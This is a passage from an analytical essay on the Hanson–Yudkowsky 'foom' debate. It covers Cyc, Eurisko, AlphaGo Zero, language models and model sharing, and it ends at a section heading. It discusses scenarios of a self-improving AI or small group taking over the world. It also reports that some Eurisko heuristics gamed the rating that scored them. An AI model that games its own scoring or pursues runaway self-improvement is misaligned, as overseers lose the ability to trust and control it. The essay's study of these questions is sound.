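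Size alone had also become less impressive. By 2012 the Cleveland Clinic had a database of 120 million statements, though these were much simpler than Cyc's. Outsiders still have little besides Cycorp's word on how well Cyc was integrated. Lenat's 95% figure for the clinic is some evidence that the parts worked together, but a former employee described finding several versions of whole systems, written up to twenty years apart, with nothing to indicate which still worked.

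Hanson also thought that none of Cyc's design choices was obviously a serious mistake. Lenat later identified one, which he and Marcus call a "trap". His team had assumed there would be one way of representing knowledge, and had searched in vain for a fast general method of reasoning with it. The special-purpose reasoners got them out of it. They kept the general engine as a last resort until around 2010, when they switched it off after noticing that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. Hanson could not have known this in 2008. The mistake hurt the project but did not end it, because the team had started to work around it in the 1980s.

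Keeping Cyc private did more damage to Hanson's case, because other AI projects could not import what they could not get.

A few people did something like what Hanson predicted. An open-source project called Texai extracted OpenCyc's content and released it in a standard format for the web. Other researchers matched Cyc's concepts with Wikipedia articles, and in 2009 a group used Wikipedia to enlarge the common-sense part of ResearchCyc by about 30%. But that moved knowledge into Cyc, whereas Hanson had expected it to move out. Liu found no applications of OpenCyc and no substantial ones of ResearchCyc.

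Even some researchers who share Lenat's aims have chosen not to use Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adopts Lenat and Marcus's sixteen requirements, adds two, and proposes to meet them without Cyc, on the grounds that Cyc is proprietary and complex. The paper also suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research, possibly because it was closed.

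Hanson's prediction therefore failed. Secrecy is a partial excuse, but universities could get ResearchCyc for about thirteen years. Cycorp was also willing to license Cyc to businesses, so a well-funded AI laboratory that badly wanted the knowledge could have tried to buy it. Cycorp did not name all its customers, and one of them may have secretly used Cyc in a serious AI project, but any such project had no visible effect on the field.

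### Was Yudkowsky fair to Cyc?

Yudkowsky's harshest claim was that Cyc had almost no knowledge of the real world, and some of Cyc's mistakes seem to support this. In 2001 the journalist Clive Thompson reported that Cyc had once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Cyc had an assertion that bronze stays bronze when it melts, and nobody had entered anything about statues that would block the conclusion. Lenat and Marcus also concede that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. They were defending a language as expressive as English, so Cyc probably lacked whatever English cannot express.

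The genome project counts against Yudkowsky's claim. Cyc's prediction about vitamin D concerned something a laboratory could measure, and Cyc would have made the same prediction if every gene and protein had had a random name. People still had to connect the symbols with blood samples, much as Deep Blue's operators had to connect its symbols with a chessboard. By Yudkowsky's renaming test, then, Cyc seems to have had some real knowledge of biochemistry, though he had granted it little more than counting. His claim is much stronger for parents, daughters and smiles, where the users already knew what the words meant and Cyc could do nothing else with them.

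He was right that Cyc lacked probabilistic reasoning, which Lenat's team had left out on purpose. Early versions attached a number to each assertion to show how certain it was, but the team removed these numbers before 1989. Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and applies rules about which arguments to prefer. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, that most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque at home, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc's rules favor the argument about Vitoria because it is more specific, so Cyc answers that Fred speaks Basque. This is reasonable, but Cyc would give the same answer whether 51% or 99% of the city spoke Basque. Cycorp did use statistical methods for some smaller jobs, such as deciding which context a sentence belonged to.

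His complaint that Cyc could not act was also accurate, and Hanson listed it too. Cyc could search databases, and it controlled a character in a game that taught 11-year-olds mathematics by having them correct the character's mistakes, but it did not see or handle anything. Lenat thought that a machine could be intelligent without a body. Lacking one hardly matters for finding patients in a hospital's records, but it may matter a great deal for general intelligence, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind.

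Yudkowsky also thought that neither more programmers nor more computing power would make Cyc dangerous, and nothing since 2008 has counted against this. Cycorp experimented with larger teams and found that they generally got less done in total, because the work became less coherent. A bigger computer would not have helped much either. If ten rules could apply at every step of an argument, each extra step would take ten times as much searching, so a computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further ahead. Even a computer as heavy as the Moon, which has nearly 10^23 times the mass of a laptop, could look only about 23 steps further than the laptop if its speed grew in proportion to its mass. The special-purpose reasoners avoid much of this searching, but people had to write every one of them.

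Hanson and Yudkowsky did not really disagree about this claim, since Hanson did not think Cyc was dangerous either. It does contradict Lenat, who had expected Cyc to learn faster and faster once it held enough knowledge. Cycorp's secrecy matters less here than elsewhere, because a company can hide a test score but would have trouble hiding a machine that had read everything and begun to make discoveries.

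Yudkowsky's last claim was that Cyc was a waste of time compared with Eurisko. Eurisko's reputation rests mainly on its win in the 1981 Traveller tournament. Most opponents had about 20 large ships, while Eurisko had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured. In a typical round Eurisko lost 15 ships and its opponent lost 5, so after four rounds the opponent would have none left and Eurisko would have 36. But Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit, and the last opponent, a human, had arrived at a similar design without Eurisko's help.

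Even so, Eurisko changed its own rules and carried ideas from one subject to another, which Cyc has never publicly done. For example, it had found that symmetry was useful in circuits, so it tried making its fleets symmetrical. Cyc was supposed to make discoveries of this kind in the last stage of its development, which it never reached. Eurisko came closer to improving itself, and Yudkowsky was right to prefer it on that measure. But Eurisko had no users except Lenat, who never released its code and often said that it was lost. After his death, people found the code in a backup of Stanford's files.

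"Wasting his life" is harder to defend. The scientist and software maker Stephen Wolfram had never managed to use Cyc himself, but in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) he called it "a magnificent experiment". He thought that, if nothing else, it had demonstrated the importance of going beyond logic alone to represent the world. Showing that an approach does not work can be a real contribution, even after forty years. But Cycorp published so little about what it tried that other researchers can learn much less from Cyc than they might have.

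## What can Cyc's failure show about content and architecture?

Cyc never began to learn for itself, but that alone does not show that Yudkowsky was right to think architecture matters more than content. He and Hanson meant different things by those two words, and a project like Cyc can fail for several reasons.

### Where each of them drew the line

On 6 December 2008 Hanson wrote that nobody could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky asked him whether a human baby gets raw data or data that its parents have already processed. Hanson answered that a baby gets raw data and has a good architecture, but that its genes also hold a lot of information about which patterns to expect and which abstractions to consider. He added that parents then point out useful patterns and tell the child a great many things.

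Yudkowsky pictured an AI in much the same way, but with much less built in at the start. Programmers would supply some of what evolution gives a baby, and the AI would work out more of it while running. Programmers would still have to include modus ponens (inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A"), some way to represent cause and effect, and Bayes' rule, which gives how far to change a belief when new evidence arrives. Hanson was happy to include these if programmers could do it cleanly, but he didn't think they would get an AI very far. He thought it would still need to inherit large parts of what humanity has accumulated.

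So both thought that a baby starts out with useful expectations, which Hanson counted as content and Yudkowsky as architecture.

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky also divided up a mind more finely, sorting everything that goes into solving a problem into five levels, though he admitted that the boundaries were partly arbitrary. When people build a bridge, the *metacognitive* level is the natural selection that built their brains. The *cognitive* level is the work of their neural circuits, which they cannot observe. Science is *metaknowledge*, or knowledge about how to find things out. What people know about gravity is *knowledge*, and the bridge itself is on the *object* level. An AI's programmers take the place of natural selection, at least until the AI can redesign itself.

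| Item | In Hanson's terms | In Yudkowsky's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc's assertion that all trees are plants | Content | It looks like knowledge, but it is fake without a working cognitive level |
| Cyc's general inference engine | Architecture | A very small part of a cognitive level |
| A baby's inborn expectations | Content | Architecture, on the cognitive level |
| A learned skill, such as testing a hunch by experiment | Content | Metaknowledge, which he also called content |

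In the case of the baby, the dispute is partly about what the words mean. Hanson's definition of 7 December, that content is modular and architecture is not, does not settle whether inborn expectations are content or architecture. A baby born without a special interest in faces might still learn most other things in the usual way, so that interest seems fairly modular. But a baby that never looked for causes would learn almost everything differently, so the habit of looking for causes is architecture by Hanson's definition.

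Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a mind must be given before it can learn the rest, a question that can be asked without the words "content" and "architecture". On 8 December Yudkowsky described asking himself how much of the AI problem comes down to large insights and how much is "unavoidable nitty-gritty". Hanson thought it was mostly nitty-gritty, regardless of whether a baby's expectations count as content or architecture.

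Hanson's broad use of "content" also makes Cyc's failure weaker evidence against his view. Lenat's team collected facts and rules of thumb but entered much less about what to notice or which patterns to expect, which Hanson also counted as content. So he could accept that Cyc failed and still hold that minds are mostly content. The failure is much harder to reconcile with Lenat's view, because he had bet that a big enough store of facts could make up for the lack of a baby's inborn equipment.

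### Four explanations

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. A few days later Hanson listed five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare. One was the lesson Lenat drew from Eurisko. Hanson conceded that Cyc had a lot of content and still did not learn fast. He suggested that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or the wrong format.

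Yudkowsky thought Cyc failed because it lacked the machinery needed to make any content useful. Cyc's history suggests another explanation, that entering knowledge by hand and reasoning over it with logic both work badly at large scale. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| What held Cyc back | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too little content | Learning speeds up as the knowledge base grows, and takes off past some size |
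| Wrong content or format | No take-off at any size, but better-chosen or differently written knowledge works with similar programs |
| No machinery to make content count | No take-off at any size or in any format, with successes only where the symbols need no link to the outside world |
| Methods that scale badly | Each new rule costs as much labour as the last, reasoning slows down as rules accumulate, and extra staff or computers help little |

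The idea that Cyc had too little content has fared worst, mainly because Lenat said how much would be enough. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was nearing the point where it could support machine learning. It eventually reached 30 million assertions, three times the number he had given in 1991, with no public sign of a take-off.

A defender could reply that assertions are the wrong thing to count. At Lenat's estimate of 80 minutes per general rule, all the labour that went into Cyc would have produced at most 3 million such rules. If only rules of that quality help a machine learn, Cyc may never have come near the threshold of 10 million. But then reaching it by hand would take several times the labour that went into Cyc.

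Hanson also suggested that Lenat may have collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong format. Hanson's general view survives if the content was wrong, but a wrong format would be harder to reconcile with it. Format is close to architecture, so Cyc would have failed by neglecting something that Guha and Lenat thought others overrated. Cyc's engineers changed the format once, moving to a richer logic in the late 1980s, and Cyc did not start to learn faster. That is some evidence against blaming the format, but both versions were logical languages, and nobody tried the same knowledge in a very different one.

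Yudkowsky's explanation fits the lack of a take-off. It also fits successes such as the chemistry exam and the genome work, where the names of the symbols do not matter, though he had expected fewer such successes.

The scaling explanation fits the record in the most detail, since the general engine became too slow to be useful and larger teams got less done. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues had said that large software was limited by its brittleness on problems its builders had not foreseen and by the labour it took. They expected common sense to help with both. Thirty years later Cycorp's programmers were still writing new code by hand when a customer's problem was too hard for Cyc.

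It is harder to tell whether Cyc scaled badly or lacked machinery it needed, and both may be true. The web searches of 2006 help a little. If typing in facts had been the only obstacle, collecting them automatically should have removed it, but people still had to weed out the errors. So Cyc needed human judgement as well as labour, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

### What a failure can refute

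Lenat wanted to show that machines learn slowly because they know so little. Cyc's failure tests that idea only if its assertions were knowledge, and Yudkowsky thought they were not. He therefore cannot use the failure as evidence that knowledge matters less than Lenat thought. He can still claim, as he did in his first comment on "I Heart Cyc", that nobody can put knowledge into a computer by typing in assertions.

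The failure is more awkward for Hanson, because he thought Cyc contained real knowledge. If Cyc had a spectacular store of knowledge and still could not learn, then a great deal of knowledge is not enough for learning. His suggestion that Cyc may have had the wrong content or format avoids this conclusion, but it also withdraws some of his praise for the knowledge base.

Biochemistry is an exception, since Cyc seems to have had some real knowledge of it. One might have expected Cyc to start learning biochemistry by itself, but there is no public sign that it did. This is a small piece of evidence against Lenat's theory of learning, even for someone who thinks the rest of Cyc was fake.

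Suppose that in 2008 someone gave each of the four explanations of what Cyc lacked a 25% chance of being right. Suppose also that if Cyc lacked only more content, there was an 80% chance it would be learning fast by the time it had 30 million assertions, and that under the other three explanations there was no chance. Cyc reached that size and was not learning fast. The chance that it lacked only more content therefore drops from 25% to about 6%, and the chance of each of the others rises to about 31%. On these invented numbers, the failure makes Lenat's explanation much less likely but does not help anyone choose among the other three.

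Suppose a more cautious believer in content had given Cyc only a 10% chance of learning fast at 30 million assertions. The same failure would then lower the chance that Cyc lacked only more content from 25% to 23%. Someone who always expects the threshold to be further off is hardly ever proved wrong, but learns almost nothing from the result. Lenat at least made a real test possible by naming sizes and dates.

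Hanson did not specify a size. One commenter on "I Heart Cyc" pointed out that no serious independent AI project had ever imported Cyc's knowledge, and asked what would convince Hanson that the knowledge had little value if that did not. Another commenter replied that no project had got far enough to need it. That could be true, but the same reply could be given however long projects went without using Cyc.

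Yudkowsky took more of a risk on this project, because he would have been wrong if Cyc had started to read and learn. It did not, and he deserves credit for that prediction. But anyone who expected the methods to scale badly would have predicted the same thing. He also could not specify the missing machinery in enough detail for somebody to build it and test whether it was what Cyc needed. Without that detail, one can blame missing machinery for the failure of almost any AI project.

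### How much can Eurisko prove?

Lenat, Hanson and Yudkowsky all drew conclusions from Eurisko, but for decades hardly anyone except Lenat could check what the program had done.

Lenat's own 1983 paper describes a great deal of human help. To prepare Eurisko for the war game Traveller, he entered 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long, and gave the program a sensible starting fleet. It ran for about 1,300 hours. After every 12 hours or so of running time, Lenat went through the results, threw out rules he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked, for a total of roughly a hundred interventions. When a program that gets this much help stops improving, it may have run out of useful changes to make, or its helper may have run out of good ones to pick.

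The same paper does not fit well with Lenat's later view that Eurisko needed common sense. He thought Eurisko did well at Traveller partly because it had no common sense, and so had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like. Other designers used rules that hold in real life, while Eurisko found loopholes in the game. He thought automated discovery generally worked best in large, little-explored subjects where everyday intuition may not be a good guide.

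In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts. After about 500 hours it had considered another thousand, and 200 of those proved interesting. Eleven of them were valuable new heuristics, but it found no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found most of what was easy to find.

One of his observations does support him. Eurisko tried to model each of its users so that it could interrupt them less or explain things better, but it learned very little about them. This did not surprise Lenat, because Eurisko had no deep model of the psychology of using computers. But the missing knowledge was of a single subject, like the chemistry that people gave Dendral.

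Eurisko is also weaker support for a foom than Yudkowsky's praise suggests. A foom needs an AI that rewrites its own cognitive level. Lenat had stored Eurisko's main control loop, which picks a topic, then a task, then a rule, as concepts that the program could edit, but he reported that whenever it tried to change this code, it caused bugs. Eurisko could choose among procedures for applying its rules, and occasionally put together a new one. But its successful changes to itself were mostly new heuristics, which are metaknowledge in Yudkowsky's terms and content in Hanson's. Lenat blamed the bugs on its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. One could equally blame the architecture, since changing the least modular part of a program is the most likely to break the rest.

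It is also unclear how reliable Eurisko's own records of its progress are. Each concept had an entry for its creator. The journalist George Johnson's 1984 report for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, describes how these entries all read "Lenat" at first, and how more and more of them later named Eurisko's heuristics. This may not mean that the program was taking over its own development, because a heuristic's rating went up when the things it had created did well, so one that got its name onto other heuristics' successes could gain a high rating without doing anything useful. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), a paper on AI systems that are meant to keep finding new ideas, notes that some of Eurisko's heuristics did behave like parasites and captured the standard that scored them. The paper recommends testing such systems by ablation, which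 means removing one part at a time and seeing what the system can no longer do, but Lenat published no such test.

The tournaments are the best answer to people who doubted that Eurisko had worked as described at all because Lenat would not show them the code. Eurisko's fleet won in 1981, the organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 a very different fleet, fast and mostly unarmoured, won again. A newcomer would be unlikely to beat devoted players two years running without a useful program, though the program might mainly have been a simulator in which Lenat could try out his own ideas.

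### The recovered code

Lenat's code for AM and EURISKO turned up in November 2023, three months after his death. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the pseudonymous Lisp programmer White_Flame remembered that Lenat's doctoral thesis named AM's files and jokingly told readers to take all four if they wanted to steal the program. A search for those names led to a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. A password had kept Lenat's files closed while he was alive. The code was dense and often had no comments, but it looked as if it might be complete.

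Another programmer, known as seveno4, then got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system that Lenat used. Anyone can now start Lenat's program with a handful of commands and choose how much it prints about what it is doing. The accompanying instructions include no results.

People have established that the program existed, that most or all of it survives, and that it runs. They have not yet shown what it discovers when nobody removes its bad rules, so the recovery has not settled whether Lenat, Yudkowsky or anyone else was right about why it stalled. The files may also differ from the version that won the tournaments. Someone who went to work for Lenat on Cyc recalled that Lenat had spent three years at Xerox working inside one saved copy of a computer's memory. That copy was full of leftovers that could affect the code unpredictably,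 and this person was certain that the copy had not survived.

Running old code can still reveal things that published descriptions leave out. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes getting the Logic Theorist, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1956 program for proving theorems in logic, to run again. The version they published could find the steps of a proof and recognise that it had one, but it could not put the proof together and print it. Readers could have seen this in the listing, but it became hard to miss once somebody had to make the program work.

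A similar study could run Eurisko for 1,300 hours with nobody removing bad rules, to measure how soon it stalls. It could also remove the heuristics one at a time to find which ones mattered. According to White_Flame, Lenat originally meant Cyc to supply knowledge to Eurisko's discovery engine, so the most informative experiment would be to connect the two and see whether Eurisko kept going much longer. Anyone who still has a copy of OpenCyc could start on this, although OpenCyc lacks most of the rules of thumb. They would also have to translate Cyc's assertions into Eurisko's language, which is the job Hanson expected serious AI projects to take on.

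## How have the two readings fared since?

Most of the useful evidence about content and architecture since 2008 has come from programs unrelated to Lenat's work. The first to restart the argument played the board game Go, which the commenter Marcello had cited in 2008 as a subject with hundreds of books of knowledge that no program could use.

### Go without human games

Go has about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves at each turn, so no computer can search it exhaustively. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned partly from 30 million positions in games between human experts, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

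Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a single neural network took in the board position and produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move the program ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The program played itself this way, recorded who won, and adjusted the network so that its guesses came closer to the search's choices and the actual results. The improved network then made the next round of searches better.

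AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). It discovered many joseki, the standard corner openings in Go, on its own, along with strategies outside the human tradition. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports that it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100–0. DeepMind then used almost the same method for chess and shogi, and later for a program that started without the rules, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

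Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program discarded all the Go knowledge that players had built up over centuries and got better. It also had a simpler design than its predecessor and needed no components from other companies, whereas he understood Hanson to expect that AI for any one field would need many parts from a market of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without improving their own algorithms. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains, because reality had turned out more extreme than his position.

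Hanson replied that he had never denied that architecture can matter a lot for a single tool. Computers have long sorted lists better than people can, and linear regression, a simple statistical method, already makes superhuman predictions. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. Most software, he wrote, solves problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and in those combinations the details matter more than the architecture. A foom would require one small system to beat the rest of the world at a range of tasks about as broad as the economy. He thought the best evidence would come from the strongest *broad* systems and how complex they turned out to be.

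Hanson was right that Go is unusual. Its rules determine the result of every move and who has won, so a program can play unlimited practice games and score them perfectly. This makes Go like addition in Yudkowsky's parable, where one short rule yields every sum. A program cannot learn the capital of France from a simulator. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map, began by learning from human games.

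Yudkowsky had expected this answer. He wrote that Hanson's side could now say that the world holds many hard-to-learn facts that people have gathered over centuries and AIs cannot absorb quickly. He suggested writing that assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

A reader of Hanson's reply who leaned towards his view named two findings that would change their mind: broad scientific agreement that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing AI systems gaining ability without becoming more complex. Language models have since provided something close to the second. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, wrote under Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had a simple, off-the-shelf design, used a great deal of computing power and beat many specialised programs.

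### Scoring the debate

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that events had supported his position more than Hanson's. He was talking to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky has also often said that reality turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own was, in the same direction, because such simple designs generalised so well.

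An outcome that surprises both men can still favour one of them. If Yudkowsky had given it a 10% chance and Hanson 2%, it would shift the odds between them five to one in Yudkowsky's favour. But this works only if both had said enough beforehand for others to work out their odds. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had not, and offered to bet on any near-term question Yudkowsky chose. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, similarly criticised Yudkowsky for implying a good record without having made forecasts that anyone could score.

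The most careful attempt to score the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published in 2023 by 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong. To avoid picking convenient quotations, 1a3orn used a single collection of roughly 700 pages, containing the 2008 posts, the 2011 debate at Jane Street and some later summaries. 1a3orn considered only predictions on which strong evidence had come in, and judged which man's view would have left a believer more surprised by that evidence.

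| Claim, as Yudkowsky would have put it | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project will rarely help another | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
| Human content matters little, given the right architecture | Hard to call; slightly Hanson if language models matter most |
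| Simple architectures will generalise widely | Yudkowsky probably did not clearly predict it |
| A few big insights separate AI from human level | Hanson, if it is about how the work gets done |

Overall, 1a3orn judged that Hanson had done a little better than Yudkowsky, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. On Cyc, 1a3orn thought Yudkowsky was "obviously right", because the most advanced systems don't need Cyc's knowledge. Hanson never wrote anything as strong as calling Cyc "promising", but his prediction that serious projects would import its knowledge failed.

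Who was right about insights depends on what one takes the disagreement to be. In 2011 Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten big insights, or even one or two, would take AI past human level, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. 1a3orn cites a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A commenter disagreed, arguing that most of the difference came from extra computing power and the engineering needed to use it, and that the idea behind the design was very simple. Both may be right, since a simple design can need a hundred small fixes before it runs well on thousands of chips.

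Yudkowsky said he had told Hanson during the debate that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can still design cars, which hints that one general system can learn many subjects. 1a3orn also searched the collection for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument.

Yudkowsky did worst on computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps of 1996. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cited estimates that, between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match one well-known image-recognition program by a factor of 44, while the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold. Another commenter doubted that this made hardware more important than algorithms, arguing that researchers in 2008 who received today's papers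 without today's chips would have got a long way quite quickly. That commenter may be right, but Yudkowsky had predicted that large amounts of hardware would be unnecessary, and the people who built these systems needed them.

Others judged the debate differently. One commenter on the review credited Yudkowsky on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson on computing power, huge investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. This commenter reached the opposite verdict from 1a3orn on exchanging content. Another reread the debate and thought Yudkowsky did largely better, despite his contempt for simple neural networks made very large. That commenter did not know how to defend Hanson's position. In the 2022 discussion under Jotto999's post, Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether AI would need separate engineering for each subject,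 but that the idea of a small group taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible than it had in 2008.

The review's narrow verdict also depends on how one counts the claims. Those about exchanging content and sharing improvements both depend on whether AI designs would converge, so Hanson gets two points for what is close to one prediction. If the two claims counted as one, he and Yudkowsky would be tied on the claims that 1a3orn found easy to judge.

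### Learning from what people wrote

Neither man described the systems that now dominate AI. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make "Paris" more likely. Repeating this over a large fraction of everything people have written produces a program that can answer questions, translate and write code. Almost all such models use one general design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

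Language models' dependence on human writing supports Hanson, who had said that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humanity has accumulated. The models learned chemistry and law from people instead of rediscovering them from first principles the way AlphaGo Zero rediscovered Go openings. 1a3orn noticed that Google's PaLM 2 paper lists 18 people for data, more than it lists for architecture.

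Yudkowsky was right that the knowledge would have to come through a learning algorithm. Nobody typed it in, and the same algorithm learned every subject. Hanson had wanted projects to share large, hand-built stores of knowledge, and he expected AIs that could use Cyc well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, called this prediction clearly wrong in the 2022 discussion.

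Davis thought that language models also count against another of Hanson's remarks, that the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture was pure fantasy. This is less clear, because human writing is not very raw data. People have already chosen what was worth writing down, sorted it into concepts and explained much of it. Hanson had made a similar point about what parents tell their children.

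Yudkowsky did not foresee text as the source either. Language models also bear on his renaming test. A transformer receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number, which it associates with a random list of values at the start of training. If someone had shuffled all the numbers beforehand, the model would have learned just as well. So it begins roughly where Cyc would be after the renaming, with symbols that mean nothing to it, and learns how they are related from the way people use them. The commenter who raised the idea of codebreaking had suggested something close to this, that a large enough body of statements might allow only one reading. People still disagree about whether the result amounts to meaning, but language models easily pass the test Yudkowsky set, which was what the program can still do after the renaming.

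They pass because a learning algorithm worked on a huge amount of text, and Cyc had neither. Its engineers could have shuffled its symbols too, but its inference engine could not learn from how they were used.

The knowledge in a language model also fits Hanson's definition of content badly, because it is not modular. The fact about Paris is spread over weights that also serve other purposes, so it is difficult to change without affecting other things. The training text is modular, since anyone can add a book to it, but the model has to be trained on the book to learn its contents.

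The generality of these models also counts against Hanson's expectations about the pace of progress. He had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability in twenty years, and estimated from the answers that human-level AI might take centuries. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, put progress in her area at 5%, a rate at which reaching human ability would take 400 years. In 2022 Christiano gave one of OpenAI's general language models ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell used, and it got nine right.

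More recent models also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programs and mathematical proofs, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's reading, but the models have already learned from human text before this training begins.

### Can one model use what another has learned?

Hanson expected a whole industry to grow together partly because AI developers would share content. Yudkowsky thought AIs could hardly share content. In 2008 he wrote that even two AIs of the same design would each form their own concept of an apple on first seeing one, and that their later thoughts about apples would then be in different languages. Hanson answered that new technologies start out in many styles and then settle on a few. He was right about that, since the field has largely settled on neural networks, and to a great extent on transformers.

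But two networks with the same design are not necessarily compatible. The simplest way to combine them, *model merging*, is to average their weights. This works when both are adapted copies of one parent. If a weight was 0.50 in the parent, 0.54 in a copy trained further on medicine and 0.48 in a copy trained further on law, the merged model gets 0.51. The merged model often keeps some of both skills.

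Suppose that in one network unit 1 detects cats and unit 2 detects dogs, while in another, trained separately, the units are reversed. Each works well, but averaging them gives a network in which both units respond half to cats and half to dogs. Commenters on the review disagreed about how serious this is. Some pointed to successful merges of language models. Others replied that these merges need a common starting point and shared early training, which most large models lack. This looks a lot like the problem Yudkowsky described.

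*Distillation* avoids it by training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The two can have quite different designs because the student never sees the teacher's weights. By 2023 hobbyists were using text from GPT-4 to train much smaller models. Distillation moves learned ability from one system to another, as Hanson expected. But the student has to learn from the teacher's outputs, whereas someone importing Cyc would have plugged in a ready-made module. One commenter thought this counted in Yudkowsky's favor, since developers still train most new models largely from scratch.

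The most direct evidence on Yudkowsky's apple comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, by Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025). An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models' lists for the same text look unrelated, and earlier methods of translating between them needed examples of the same text in both. Jha and colleagues trained a translator without such pairs. It had to produce lists with the same overall pattern as the second model's, and to recover roughly the original list when translating back. It worked for models with different designs, sizes and training data. The translated lists revealed enough about the original documents that the researchers warned of a security risk for databases that store embeddings.

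So separately trained models may have different languages for their thoughts, as Yudkowsky said, but the languages are similar enough in structure that someone can translate between them without a dictionary. This result favors Hanson, and it supports the codebreaking argument about Cyc better than anything available in 2008. But an embedding records what a text is about, and transferring a skill between models, such as how to prove a theorem, is much harder. The models had also learned from broadly similar human writing, so part of the common structure may come from the people who wrote it.

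### How far ahead can one project get?

In 2017 Yudkowsky suggested that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason would be Google's special chips or DeepMind's concentration of expertise. Others did build versions of it. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) lists two open-source ones, ELF OpenGo and KataGo, as well as Rémi Coulom's Crazy Zero, which became superhuman with limited hardware. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), Liu and Wang trained a program to about the level of the original AlphaGo in five months on seven graphics chips, without using search during training.

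DeepMind therefore lost its lead in Go, as Hanson would have expected. But it kept that lead for some time after its program had gone from beginner to superhuman in three days. A general AI that improved that fast could do a great deal before anyone copied it.

Team sizes have also grown. Yudkowsky imagined that a small group might build the decisive AI, and in the 2000s his institute was raising money to do so. When Christiano called this implausible in 2022, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 for GPT-3. Christiano answered that GPT-2 was a long way from taking over the world, and that the more powerful projects were already much bigger. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

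By late 2026 the best downloadable models were some months behind the best commercial ones. Distillation helps keep the gap small, because a laboratory that sells access to a model also sells outputs that others can use to train theirs. The leading laboratories also had stronger unreleased models, so the real gap was larger than the public one. Even so, several companies compete at the front, and none has left the rest of the world behind. This fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. It is weaker evidence about a future foom, because in Yudkowsky's scenario a lead of a few months would be more than enough once an AI could improve itself well.

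How soon that could happen depends on how much AI research AI can do. Suppose research consisted entirely of separate tasks, AI agents did their share instantly, and people did the rest at the old speed. Research would go twice as fast if agents did half the work and ten times as fast if they did 90%, so the last few tasks left to people would matter most. The real speed-up would be smaller, since someone has to choose which tasks to hand over and deal with the failures. It also wouldn't necessarily compound. Yudkowsky's feedback factor *k* depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which can't be inferred from the share of tasks that agents can do.

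### A core that nobody has found

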